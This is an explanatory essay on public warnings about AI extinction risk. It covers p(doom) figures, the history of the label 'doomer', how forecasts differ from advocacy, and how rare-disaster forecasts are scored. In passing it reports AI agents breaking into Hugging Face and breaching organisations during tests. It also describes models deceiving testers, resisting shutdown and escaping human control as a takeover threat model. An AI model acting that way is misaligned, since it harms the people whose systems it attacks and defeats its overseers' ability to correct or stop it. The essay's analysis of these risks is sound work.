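# Warning the public about AI risks that have not yet materialised, and the label "doomer"

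## Public warnings about AI and the word "doomer"

Since the mid-2010s, a growing number of researchers, company heads and campaigners have warned the public that artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm on a much larger scale than it has so far, up to human extinction. Some of them build the systems they warn about. Their opponents often call them "doomers", a word that came from older disputes over oil and the climate and kept some of its earlier meaning. Most of the harms have not happened and may never happen, which makes the warnings hard to judge. People on both sides also often use the same few terms to mean different things.

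### Speculative risk, warning and p(doom)

A speculative risk is a harm that has not occurred but for which someone can describe a plausible mechanism. Because there is no data on how often it happens, nobody can price it the way insurers price the risk of house fires, which happen every day.

AI-assisted fraud falls outside the definition because it already happens. In February 2024, Hong Kong police reported that an employee of a multinational firm had paid out about 25 million US dollars after a video call in which his colleagues were deepfakes, or computer-made likenesses. Police forces and banks count such cases. Someone who warns about AI fraud may get next year's figure wrong, but is extending a known trend.

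AI help with a biological weapon is harder to classify. People have tried biological attacks without AI: the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over a district of Tokyo in 1993, to no effect. Developers can also measure whether a model helps with single steps of the work. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 each released a model under stricter safeguards because they could not rule out that it would help a beginner, though neither company claimed to have proof that it would. Nobody has publicly shown an attack in which a model's help was decisive. The harm is therefore still speculative by the definition, but there is real evidence about parts of the mechanism. Much confusion comes from treating a lack of frequency data as a lack of evidence.

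In the usual account of extinction through loss of control, AI systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend, people can no longer correct or stop them, and eventually everyone dies. This outcome is wholly speculative, since it has never happened and nobody would survive to study it. Evidence can still bear on individual steps, such as whether models deceive their testers or whether agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) take unauthorised actions. Whether and how those steps would lead to extinction is a matter of argument, and a person can accept every reported incident and still find the overall account unconvincing.

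An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, the extreme case, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Many people who warn about AI fear the second outcome, in which humans survive but no longer decide anything important, and do not expect everybody to die.

A warning is a public statement that a harm is likely enough to justify action now. It need not include a probability, but when people give one for AI causing an existential catastrophe, they usually use the informal term p(doom). The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. Newspapers began using the term in 2023.

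A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a given date, but many p(doom) figures come without the event, the date or both. The figure can depend heavily on which event is meant. In the spring of 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later worked at the US government's AI Safety Institute, put human extinction at about 20 per cent and a takeover by AI at about the same, with some overlap. He gave about 50 per cent for the broader possibility that humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of building powerful AI. A writer could therefore accurately quote either 20 or 50 per cent as his p(doom).

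The time span and the conditions vary just as much, so it would be a mistake to rank the estimates against one another. Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Safety Institute, gave 50 per cent in October 2026, conditional on someone building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 14.4 per cent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a hundred years. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

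Some published p(doom) values are not estimates. Lists of these values give that of Holden Karnofsky, formerly head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, as "10–90%", but this was the range of answers he could respect. He wrote in 2022 that he had little sympathy with anyone who felt highly confident either way about whether AI would take over in a specific scenario where transformative AI arrives very soon.

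### From *Superintelligence* to the autumn of 2026

The present dispute more or less began in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, though fear of machines that outthink people is much older. Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than humans would have reason, for almost any goal it might have, to gather resources and resist being switched off, and that nobody knew how to give it goals that people could live with. That December, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end mankind. Early in 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and later ran OpenAI, wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Other threats, such as an engineered virus, seemed to him more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every last human,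 so his ranking depended more on how bad the worst case would be than on how likely it was.

Critics still treat Bostrom's book as the founding text. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, calls it the bible of the movement and points to a passage estimating that the reachable universe could hold about 10^58 minds, biological or digital, before its heat death. If that many minds are at stake, even a tiny probability of extinction outweighs almost any loss in the present. Haldar is right that some of the people who warn about AI reason this way, but the warning does not depend on it. Someone who cares only about the eight billion people now alive, and thinks there is a few per cent chance of losing them, has enough reason to warn the public.

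Warnings about AI first reached most of the public in 2023. OpenAI released its model GPT-4 on 14 March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, left Google and began to speak about the dangers.

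On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside work on dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. More than a hundred professors of AI signed it, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. David Krueger, then an AI researcher at Cambridge, had proposed the format because a single sentence could win wider agreement than a letter. It did, but it left out everything the signatories disagreed on: how likely extinction was, when and how it might happen, and what to do about it. Unlike the pause letter, which had called for one specific action by a specific group of companies, the statement called only for the risk to receive attention.

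The warning quickly drew both official attention and criticism. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and said his government was looking at the matter very carefully. The White House press secretary said that the risks had to be reduced before the opportunities could be seized. People at Human Rights Watch and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that attention should go to harms AI was already causing, and Gebru noted that the warnings came from people who had put billions into the companies concerned. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered that societies can manage several risks at once.

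Two years on, the tone in Washington had changed. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. In August David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said the doomer narratives had been wrong. In those narratives, he said, one laboratory would pull far ahead of the others with a system that improved itself, but none had. The warnings continued. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. In the same month Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

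In 2026, people warning about AI had incidents to point to. OpenAI reported in August that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Several insiders gave warnings in September. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the danger, Hubinger gave his figure, and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for coordination on the speed of development. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who had said 2 per cent in early 2023, gave a range of 5 to 50 per cent in October, though it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from a change in his view rather than in the question.

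Human extinction from AI is still a speculative risk. But AI agents have now left their bounds during a test and attacked a stranger's computers, which was once only a hypothetical scenario.

### Where "doomer" comes from

According to Merriam-Webster's *doomer* entry, the word once meant a judge who pronounced sentence and, on the Elizabethan stage, someone who foretold misfortune. Its modern use began in discussions of peak oil, the moment when world extraction begins its final decline. Barry Popik, who collects early uses of American words, dates it to 23 February 2005 on a peak oil message board. A member there was sorting the best-known contributors into optimists, moderates and doomers, and described doomers as people who thought it was "all over for the human race".

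Forum members disputed the word almost at once. In March 2005 another member refused to let a friend call himself a doomer. He wrote that doomers slink into their holes, whereas the friend had produced a book and hundreds of posts, which nobody who thought all effort futile would do. By July someone was asking whether the label was itself dangerously optimistic, a way to avoid hearing bad news. By August someone else was describing life as a happy doomer. Within six months the forum had raised most of the arguments people now have over the word in debates about AI, including the central confusion over whether it refers to what a person expects or to whether he has given up.

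Newspapers began to notice doomers in 2008. In March of that year, Patrick White of the Canadian *Globe and Mail* wrote about Paul Chefurka, a self-described doomer who advised his readers to eat lower on the food chain, refit their houses and think twice about having children. White also quoted Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger who urged fellow doomers to keep a positive attitude. These doomers expected collapse and prepared for it, without necessarily despairing.

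Despair became a standard part of the word's meaning ten years later. In September 2018, users of the anonymous forum 4chan began sharing a joke cartoon of the Doomer, a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had stopped trying. The name was one of a series of plays on "boomer". Playlists of slowed-down post-punk accompanied the cartoon and drew large audiences during the Covid lockdowns, and people who first met the word this way learned it as the name of a mood.

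The word "doomer" then became associated with an argument in climate politics. *Deep Adaptation*, a 2018 paper by the sustainability professor Jem Bendell, held that a near-term breakdown of civilisation was unavoidable and that people should prepare to live with it. Readers had downloaded it more than half a million times by March 2020, and the BBC described it as the nearest thing to a manifesto for self-described climate doomers. The novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in *The New Yorker* in 2019 that people should stop pretending they could avert catastrophe. Michael Mann, a climate scientist who has spent much of his career warning about climate change, called Bendell's paper pseudo-scientific nonsense and its framing a "crypto-denialism" that would lead to the same inaction as outright denial.

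Mann accepted that climate change is dangerous but objected to the claim that it was too late. So in the climate dispute, people who warned of the danger used "doomer" against people who had stopped believing in remedies. In the AI debate, the people who use the word mostly doubt the danger, and they apply it to people who are asking for remedies.

How the word "doomer" came to be used in debates about AI is only partly documented, but the worry behind that use came first. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a post on LessWrong, criticised how the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) presented itself to outsiders, though its writer later added that the criticism no longer applied. Around 2012 another LessWrong post, *Against "AI risk"*, argued that the institute and the forum sometimes gave the impression of a doomsday cult and would do better not to dwell on one particular doomsday.

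One of the earliest clearly dated uses of "doomer" or a related word about AI is from April 2022, though older ones may well survive in chat logs and on Twitter. On April Fools' Day, Yudkowsky posted a text saying that survival was now unattainable and that the remaining aim should be to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. His readers disagreed about how serious he was. One objected that this attitude would push people towards "ineffective doomerism". The word still had Mann's meaning here, since the reader shared the concern about AI and was objecting to surrender.

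Within a year the meaning of "doomer" had shifted. On 13 March 2023, the day before GPT-4 came out, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). He listed how likely various people worried about AI thought a catastrophe was, from Aaronson's 2 per cent to Yudkowsky's more than 90, and put his own estimate at about 33. As the title suggests, being a doomer had become a matter of degree, measured by the probability a person gave, and no longer meant having given up. The press then took up the word. Three days after the extinction statement in May, Matteo Wong wrote in *The Atlantic* that "AI doomerism" was a decoy, and by this time the word covered the heads of the largest AI companies.

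Merriam-Webster, in an entry last updated in July 2025, defines a doomer as an extreme pessimist, often one who believes that nothing can be done and that efforts to solve the problem are futile. One of its examples, from *Ars Technica* in January 2025, concerns the prominent backers of a California bill to regulate AI, whom critics called "AI doomers". The backers presumably thought a law would help, so the example does not fit the belief that efforts are futile, which is the insulting part of the definition.

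Few of the people described as "doomers" call themselves that. In TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, the anthropologist Spencer Kaplan, who has done fieldwork among AI safety researchers around San Francisco, says he never heard one of them use the word for themselves. Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, calls the word a group signifier. He means that people who say "doomer" show that they belong with the effective accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as they can, and that they see the other person as an opponent.

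Both observations are a little too simple. *Open letter to doomers*, a post from inside the worried community, proposes that people introduce themselves with the words "I'm a doomer" to find one another, while *some reasons to not say doomer*, from the same community, argues that the term makes people think less clearly. The critics who use it are also more varied than Green suggests. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* describes doomers as, among other things, making a business of panic, and cites Yudkowsky as one example. Ruby Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, published by the Social Science Research Council, groups doomers with AI optimists because both expect machines to surpass human intelligence, though they differ over what follows. Thelot finds the warnings more interesting as a sign of ancient anxieties than as a guide to policy. That may be a fair account of why the story appeals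 to people, but it doesn't settle whether the story is true.

### Who is a doomer?

People now use "doomer" for at least three views about extinction from AI. The first is that it is plausible enough to justify effort and some sacrifice to prevent it. The second is that it is highly probable but still worth trying to prevent. The third is fatalism, the belief that it will happen whatever anyone does.

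The 2023 statement expresses the view that extinction is plausible enough to act on, and a wide range of people hold that view. Alexander remarks that the average online debate is between someone who puts the risk at zero and someone who puts it at any other number. If any other number makes someone a doomer, a listener learns very little from the label. It would cover Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (about 15 per cent), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum (12 per cent), and the statistician Nate Silver (5 to 10 per cent). It would leave out the investor Marc Andreessen, who puts the risk at zero, and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who thinks an asteroid is more likely to wipe out humanity.

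Yudkowsky and others at MIRI hold that extinction is highly probable. Yudkowsky puts the probability above 95 per cent, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at Louisville, puts it at 99.9 per cent or higher. The word "doomer", in its everyday sense of an extreme pessimist, fits these people best, but it is misleading even for them because their near-certainty is conditional. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book begins with "if". They expect everyone to die if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they campaign to stop it from being built, which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed.

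Hardly anyone holds the fatalist view about AI. Yudkowsky's April post comes closest, since it describes survival as unattainable, but it also recommends work that would improve humanity's odds, however slightly. Bendell and Franzen have no real counterpart in the AI debate. The harshest sense of "doomer", the fatalist whom 4chan drew and Mann attacked, therefore applies to the fewest people.

In 2024 Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, tried to replace "doomer" with a scale. People who put the risk below 2 per cent would be "AGI risk fractionalists", those from 2 to 20 "AGI-wary", those from 20 to 80 "AGI-alarmed", and those above 80 "AGI-grim". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans in every area. He proposed separate terms for what people want done about building it, since two people with the same estimate may disagree completely about policy. The names have not caught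 on, but separating risk estimates from policy views is still useful, as three well-known cases show.

Geoffrey Hinton clearly thinks extinction from AI is plausible enough to act on. In June 2024 he said that his own independent impression put the chance above 50 per cent, but that with everything considered he would say 10 to 20 per cent. On Bensinger's scale, his independent estimate makes him "alarmed", and the one that allows for other people's opinions makes him "wary". Nothing he says is fatalist. He wants companies to devote far more of their computing power to safety, which implies that he believes this would help.

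Dario Amodei's estimate of 25 per cent is higher than Hinton's considered figure, and he signed the extinction statement. He also runs one of the leading AI companies, and in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the good that AI could do, he wrote that people who take him for a doomer because he talks so much about risk are mistaken. One can think his position inconsistent or self-serving. He is plainly a doomer if the word means someone who thinks catastrophe is a serious possibility, but not if it means someone who wants the technology stopped.

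Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, fits the label "doomer" worst of all. He testified beside Altman before the US Senate in May 2023 in favour of regulation, and he fears that unreliable systems used by millions of people will lead to disinformation, crime and people acting on bad advice. He doubts that today's language models lead to superintelligence and thinks extinction very unlikely, which puts him closer to LeCun than to Hinton, but he still signed the March 2023 letter that asked the laboratories to stop. People occasionally also use "doomer" for those who think AI will stay weak, so Marcus could be called one because of his doubts about the technology as well as his warnings.

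## How a forecast of danger differs from pessimism and from advocacy

Someone who says that AI might kill everyone may be estimating a probability, describing one way it could happen, calling for a law, or just showing a gloomy temperament. Listeners often can't tell which, so they respond to a forecast by commenting on the forecaster's mood, or to a proposed law by questioning the predicted dates. It helps to ask what would show each kind of statement to be wrong.

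### What would prove each of them wrong

An invented example of a danger is that, before the end of 2030, criminals will use an AI system to cut off electricity to a city of more than a million people for a week.

An analyst who puts the chance of a blackout at 10 per cent is making a forecast. She thinks the lights are nine times as likely to stay on as to go out, and neither outcome would prove her wrong. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent. Testing any other forecaster takes a long list of their forecasts, in which the events they called 10 per cent likely should have happened about one time in ten.

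A scenario is a detailed account of one way events could go. In this case, thieves might steal a model in March 2029, use it to find a flaw in a power company's software, and strike during a cold spell. Each added detail makes the scenario less probable, because every part has to come true, but usually makes it easier to believe. The writer is mistaken if one of the steps could not happen, for example because the company's controls have no connection to any outside network, but not if events simply take another course. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of a race to superintelligence published in 2025, is a scenario.

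An engineer who tells the public that power companies should disconnect their controls now to guard against a cyberattack is giving a warning. Ten years without an attack would not prove her wrong. She was wrong if, given what people could have known when she spoke, an attack was too unlikely or disconnecting the controls too ineffective to justify the trouble.

Advocacy can fail even where the danger is real. A campaigner might want a law that licenses powerful models, but the law might do nothing to stop criminals who have already stolen one from causing a blackout. The law might also be good for other reasons, even if a blackout was never likely.

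Pessimism is a disposition, so there is no single claim to test. The evidence that a man is a pessimist is that his forecasts about AI, elections, harvests and his own health all turn out too dark. If he predicts that a software flaw will cause a blackout, his record is a good reason to discount any probability that rests on his judgement alone. His argument about the flaw still deserves attention, because anyone can check it.

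Fatalists claim that nothing anyone does will change the odds. This is the strongest claim and the easiest to refute, because one counterexample disproves it. A power company that makes itself safer by pulling out a cable is such a counterexample.

### *The Limits to Growth*

The best-known case of readers mistaking scenarios for predictions is *The Limits to Growth*, by Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972). In 1970 the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, officials and industrialists, had asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study where the world was heading. *The Limits to Growth* described the results of a computer model that tracked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100 and linked them through feedback loops. For example, as industry uses up ore, the remaining ore gets poorer, and mining it takes more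 of the capital that industry needs to keep going.

The standard run in *The Limits to Growth* assumed no great change in human values or in how the system worked. Industry grew until investment could no longer keep up with wear and tear, then collapsed and took farming and health services with it, and population fell. With twice the resources, growth still ended in collapse, this time because of pollution. The book described this as "prediction" only in the most limited sense, and compared it to predicting the path of a thrown ball. Anyone can tell that the ball will go up, slow down and fall, but telling where and when it will land takes far better data. The book left the vertical scales off its graphs so that nobody would read numbers from them.

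Readers found numbers anyway, in a table of reserves that had little to do with the model. The table gave three lifetimes for each resource. If known reserves last *s* years at today's rate of use, and use grows by a fraction *g* each year, they will last ln(1 + *gs*)/*g* years. Copper would last 36 years at the current rate, 21 years if use grew by 4.6 per cent a year, and 48 years with the same growth but five times the known reserves. The table was meant to show how little a fivefold increase in reserves helps when use grows exponentially.

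The writer Ronald Bailey, whom Greenpeace quotes in a defence of the book, claimed that it gave dates by which the world would run out of eight resources, starting with gold in 1981 and ending with copper, lead and natural gas in 1993. Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish critic of environmental campaigns, lists a dozen resources that he says should have run out before 2013 and calls the book spectacularly wrong. Greenpeace replies that such critics made the predictions up. This is not quite fair, because adding the middle of the book's three sets of lifetimes to 1972 gives Bailey's dates, except for natural gas, which is off by a year. But the critics picked the set with the shortest lifetimes, which allows for no new discoveries, and left out the assumptions. The Earthbound Report (2010), a blog, rightly describes the figures as a range of depletion scenarios. Amy Myers Jaffe and Robert Manning were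 more careless, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2000 that the book gave the world 550 billion barrels of oil, which would run out by 1990. The book's table lists 455 billion barrels, and the shortest lifetime it gives for them ends in 1992.

The model did not use those lifetimes. For the standard run, Meadows and colleagues assumed a 250-year supply of all resources at 1970 rates of use, so copper running out in 1993 could not have contributed to the modelled collapse.

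The book does make a forecast, so defenders who find no predictions in it also overstate their case. The team wrote, in italics, that without major change in the present system, growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". This forecast has a condition, a deadline and a probability of 100 per cent. The deadline falls in the 2070s, so nobody can check the forecast yet. Its weakness is that the team never defined a major change. If growth is still going on in 2075, a defender could cite solar panels or falling birth rates as evidence that the system changed.

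Economists who criticised *The Limits to Growth* in 1972 argued that when a resource becomes scarce, its price rises and people switch to something else (Jacobs and Likaj, 2022). This is the proper way to criticise a scenario, because it disputes a step in the mechanism. The model runs with doubled resources and heavy recycling partly answer the objection, since pollution ended growth in those runs too. However, the team admitted that it had little data on how pollution affects life expectancy and had used a cautious guess.

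Admirers, in turn, have judged *The Limits to Growth* generously. The Earthbound Report mentions a 2008 comparison in which thirty years of data matched the main features of the book's standard run fairly well, and an essay on the site Resilience says the world is still following that run closely. But the run shows growth for most of those thirty years, so many models that never collapse would have fitted the data as well. *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material*, an online review, finds that both critics and sympathisers have misrepresented the book.

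Few of them dwell on the book's other two conclusions, which were that people could still avoid the collapse shown in its graphs and reach a stable and decent way of life, and that the sooner they started, the better their chances.

### Why a warning needs no pessimism

Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on four things: the probability *p* of the harm, the loss *L* if it comes, the share *r* of the risk that the precaution removes, and its cost *C*. On average it saves *p* × *L* × *r*, so it is worth taking when

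*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*.

Suppose a disaster would cost £100 billion, and a precaution costing £1 billion would halve its probability, *p*. The precaution is worth taking if *p* × 100 × 0.5 is greater than 1, which means *p* must be above 2 per cent. Somebody who puts *p* at 3 per cent expects the precaution to save £1.5 billion, and somebody who puts it at 30 per cent expects it to save £15 billion. Both should act and have reason to tell other people to act, although the first is by any ordinary standard an optimist, since he thinks it 97 per cent likely that nothing will happen. People who insure their houses reason in much the same way and don't expect a fire.

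The two people disagree about more expensive measures. If the precaution costs 5 and still halves the risk, the threshold for taking it rises to 10 per cent, and only the person who puts the risk at 30 per cent should want it. This is roughly how two people can agree that governments should pay for safety tests on new AI models but disagree about a worldwide halt.

They may also disagree about *r*, the share of the risk that a measure would remove. If the risk is 30 per cent, a treaty that halves it saves 15 and is well worth a price of 1. If half the world ignores the treaty and it removes only a hundredth of the risk, it saves 0.3 and is not worth the price. The fatalist thinks *r* is zero, so even if he puts the risk at 99 per cent, he has less reason to act than the optimist who puts it at 3 per cent. A high *p* is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a warning. Arguments that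 consider only someone's p(doom) leave out the other three quantities.

### Huw Price's "big bang, low bar"

In the case of AI, people dispute all four quantities. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), argued that this is no excuse for waving the danger away. He was answering an editorial in the journal *Nature* that had done so the year before. His argument goes roughly like this:

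1. People who decide under uncertainty should weigh what each kind of error would cost.
2. So the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before anyone may safely ignore it.
3. If AI could cause human extinction, wrongly dismissing the danger would be about the costliest error there is.
4. Many leading scientists in the field think that it could, and the probabilities they give are far from tiny.
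5. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to set the concern aside, and it is a very heavy one.

Price takes the first premise from the philosopher of science Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they are not having, because sending home someone who is having one would be far worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is considered worse. Neither practice is irrational. Douglas concludes that scientists, like everyone else, should consider the harm their errors could do, rather than only report what they find and leave the consequences to others.

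The harm an error would do affects how sure someone should be before speaking or acting, but not how likely the event is. People on both sides sometimes miss this. A doctor is prudent to order a test because a heart attack would be terrible, but she misinforms the patient if she tells him for the same reason that he has probably had one. Similarly, someone who raises his stated probability of extinction because extinction would be so bad has let his wish to warn people distort his forecast.

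To show how low the bar should be, Price uses the airline accident rate, which is about one serious accident in ten million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from AI that threatens the species. It is crude mainly because the airline rate is measured per flight, and AI has no equivalent unit. One in ten million per year, per model and per century are very different standards. But worried researchers' estimates are so far above all of these that the choice hardly affects his conclusion.

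The argument depends more on the fourth premise. Price grants that major figures hold both views and says he is not taking a side, but he claims that the two sides do not need equally good arguments. Those who worry have to show that the danger is credible, while those who dismiss it have to show that it is negligible, even allowing for the chance that they are wrong. A sceptic who is 99 per cent sure still leaves a 1 per cent chance of the worst possible outcome.

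It follows that people should take the danger seriously. Attention and research require few resources, so *C* in the formula is small and even a very small *p* justifies them. Price does not show that a moratorium or a ban on open models would pass the same test.

#### "These probabilities are guesses"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the first objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They see only three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic: counting how often similar things have happened, deriving the probability from a theory, or asking people to trust the forecaster's judgement. They conclude that none of these supports the figures now in circulation, because nothing similar has happened, no adequate theory exists, and nobody has shown good judgement about this sort of event. They accept such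 forecasts as an academic exercise, but argue that a government needs a better reason than a guess to restrict open models, because doing so burdens particular people.

Price replies that these risks differ from ordinary ones only in degree. The engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to rely on either, and risk managers constantly work with imprecise and contested numbers. Doing nothing is also a choice, so anyone who refuses to estimate the risk has in effect accepted it, whatever its size.

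That is a good answer to people who want to ignore the danger until someone can measure it, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to costly policies in particular. How much the guesswork matters depends on how probable the danger must be before a measure is worth taking. If the threshold is 0.1 per cent, and serious estimates run from 1 to 50 per cent, it makes little difference which estimate is right. If the threshold is 10 per cent, the decision rests on a guess, and the people who would pay for the measure are entitled to complain.

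#### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call the second objection Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to give you 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in return. You don't believe him, but you can't rule it out completely. However small a probability you give his promise, he can raise the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. In the same way, if *L* can be as large as anyone likes, then *p* × *L* × *r* can exceed any cost, and following the formula would mean forbidding almost everything that somebody can imagine ending in disaster.

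Price calls this a reasonable point. He says that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and no expert vouches for the mugger. He also thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are very far from tiny.

This works for someone who puts the probability of extinction at a few per cent and counts only the people now alive, but not for those who rely on Bostrom's 10^58 future minds, because their argument depends entirely on the size of *L*. Price's two replies also depend on each other. He can answer the mugging objection because the probabilities are high, but Narayanan and Kapoor call those same probabilities guesses.

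Cremer and Kemp (2024), who study existential risk themselves, doubt that multiplying probabilities by losses is the right method under this much uncertainty, and note that it departs from good practice in disaster planning and climate science. They also warn of "response risk", the harm that people can do in reacting to a threat. That harm belongs under *C* in the formula, but people who are frightened of an infinite loss rarely consider it.

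### Scoring forecasts of rare disasters

People who forecast serious disasters with some care will usually look wrong, because such disasters are rare. Scoring rules are meant to judge them more fairly. The most common is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average, over all the forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, and zero is perfect.

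Suppose one of ten separate risks comes about. A careful forecaster who gave each a 10 per cent chance has a squared error of 0.01 on each of the nine that did not happen and 0.81 on the one that did, for an average of 0.09. An alarmist who gave each a 50 per cent chance averages 0.25. A denier who gave each a 0 per cent chance has no error on nine and an error of 1 on the other, for an average of 0.10.

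The rule penalises the alarmist heavily, but the careful forecaster's score differs by only 0.01 from that of a man who declared impossible something that then happened. The logarithmic score separates these two more clearly. It takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to each actual outcome and, as before, averages the results.

| Probability given to each of the ten risks | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
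|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 0.0998 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.10 | infinite |

By this measure, a person who said one in a thousand for each risk does about as badly as one who said 50 per cent, and the denier's score can never recover. Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. The rules differ in how harshly they penalise misplaced certainty, and there is a good case for a harsh penalty where missing a disaster would do great harm. But even the logarithmic score penalises the denier only if a disaster happens. If each risk really was 10 per cent, there is still a 35 per cent chance that none of the ten will happen, and then the denier has a perfect record under either rule.

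Nobody can properly score forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record the result if it happened. Every recorded outcome will be survival, so people who deny the risk will always score best. Their lead needn't mean much, though, because survival can discredit very high forecasts that come with a date but is weak evidence against moderate ones. Evan Hubinger's figure was more than 10 per cent within a decade. If he had said exactly 10 per cent, human survival to 2036 would favour a forecast of 0 per cent over his by a ratio of 1 to 0.9, which is almost no evidence. It would favour 0 per cent over an unconditional forecast of 95 per cent for the same decade by 20 to 1.

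People can score forecasts about the earlier steps, such as whether an agent will break out of a test by a given year. A good record on those forecasts is some reason to trust a person's judgement about AI. It is much less reason to trust their judgement about whether a loss of control would lead to everyone's death, since no one has a record on that step.

#### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Warnings raise a further difficulty because they are meant to change what happens. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that a public prediction can stop itself from coming true. Marx had predicted that wealth would become ever more concentrated and workers ever poorer. Socialists spread the message, workers formed unions, and the unions slowed or stopped the trend. Merton later called this a "suicidal prophecy", but it is the best possible result for someone who gives a warning.

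It also makes the warning hard to judge afterwards. If the harm doesn't happen, the warning may have been a false alarm, the danger may have been real but people were lucky, or people may have acted in time to prevent it. All three look the same from outside, so critics can count every year without the harm as evidence of a false alarm, and campaigners can count it as a success.

The remedy is to state in advance how the forecast depends on what people do. A forecaster might put the chance of some defined AI disaster by 2035 at 20 per cent if companies carry on as they are, and at 10 per cent if governments make them pass outside safety tests first. If governments require the tests and no disaster occurs by 2035, the 20 per cent forecast no longer applies, so critics can't count it as a failure. The two figures also give the *r* in the formula, since a fall from 20 to 10 per cent removes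 half the risk.

Conditional forecasts have weaknesses of their own. If forecasters estimate the risk both with and without strict tests, only one of the two estimates can ever be scored, because only one of the conditions will occur. The condition also has to be more precise than the "no major change" of *The Limits to Growth*. And governments may introduce strict tests only after something alarming has happened, so the risk could be higher in a world with tests than in one without, even though the tests reduce it. Forecasters therefore have to make clear that they are estimating the effect of the tests, not just what they would infer about the danger from the tests being introduced. Most published values of p(doom) fall well short of this standard. Even Geoffrey Irving's conditional 50 per cent does not show how much any particular policy would reduce the risk.

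### Does advocacy cost experts their credibility?

Someone who makes a conditional forecast tells people what each choice would probably lead to and leaves the choice to them. Many experts feel they should go further. Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, distinguished four roles for experts in *The Honest Broker* (2007). The pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in their use. The science arbiter answers politicians' factual questions. The issue advocate argues for one course of action. The honest broker sets out the whole range of options, including some she dislikes. Pielke regards all four as legitimate. He objects to stealth advocates, who claim to be reporting the science while they use it to push a policy.

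Some people both forecast and advocate. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence for governments and recommends no policies, and he also signed the letter that asked AI laboratories to pause. This is acceptable as long as his audience knows which role he is in. A speaker could most easily hide advocacy in a stated probability, because he can choose the figure for its effect and nobody can prove that he did.

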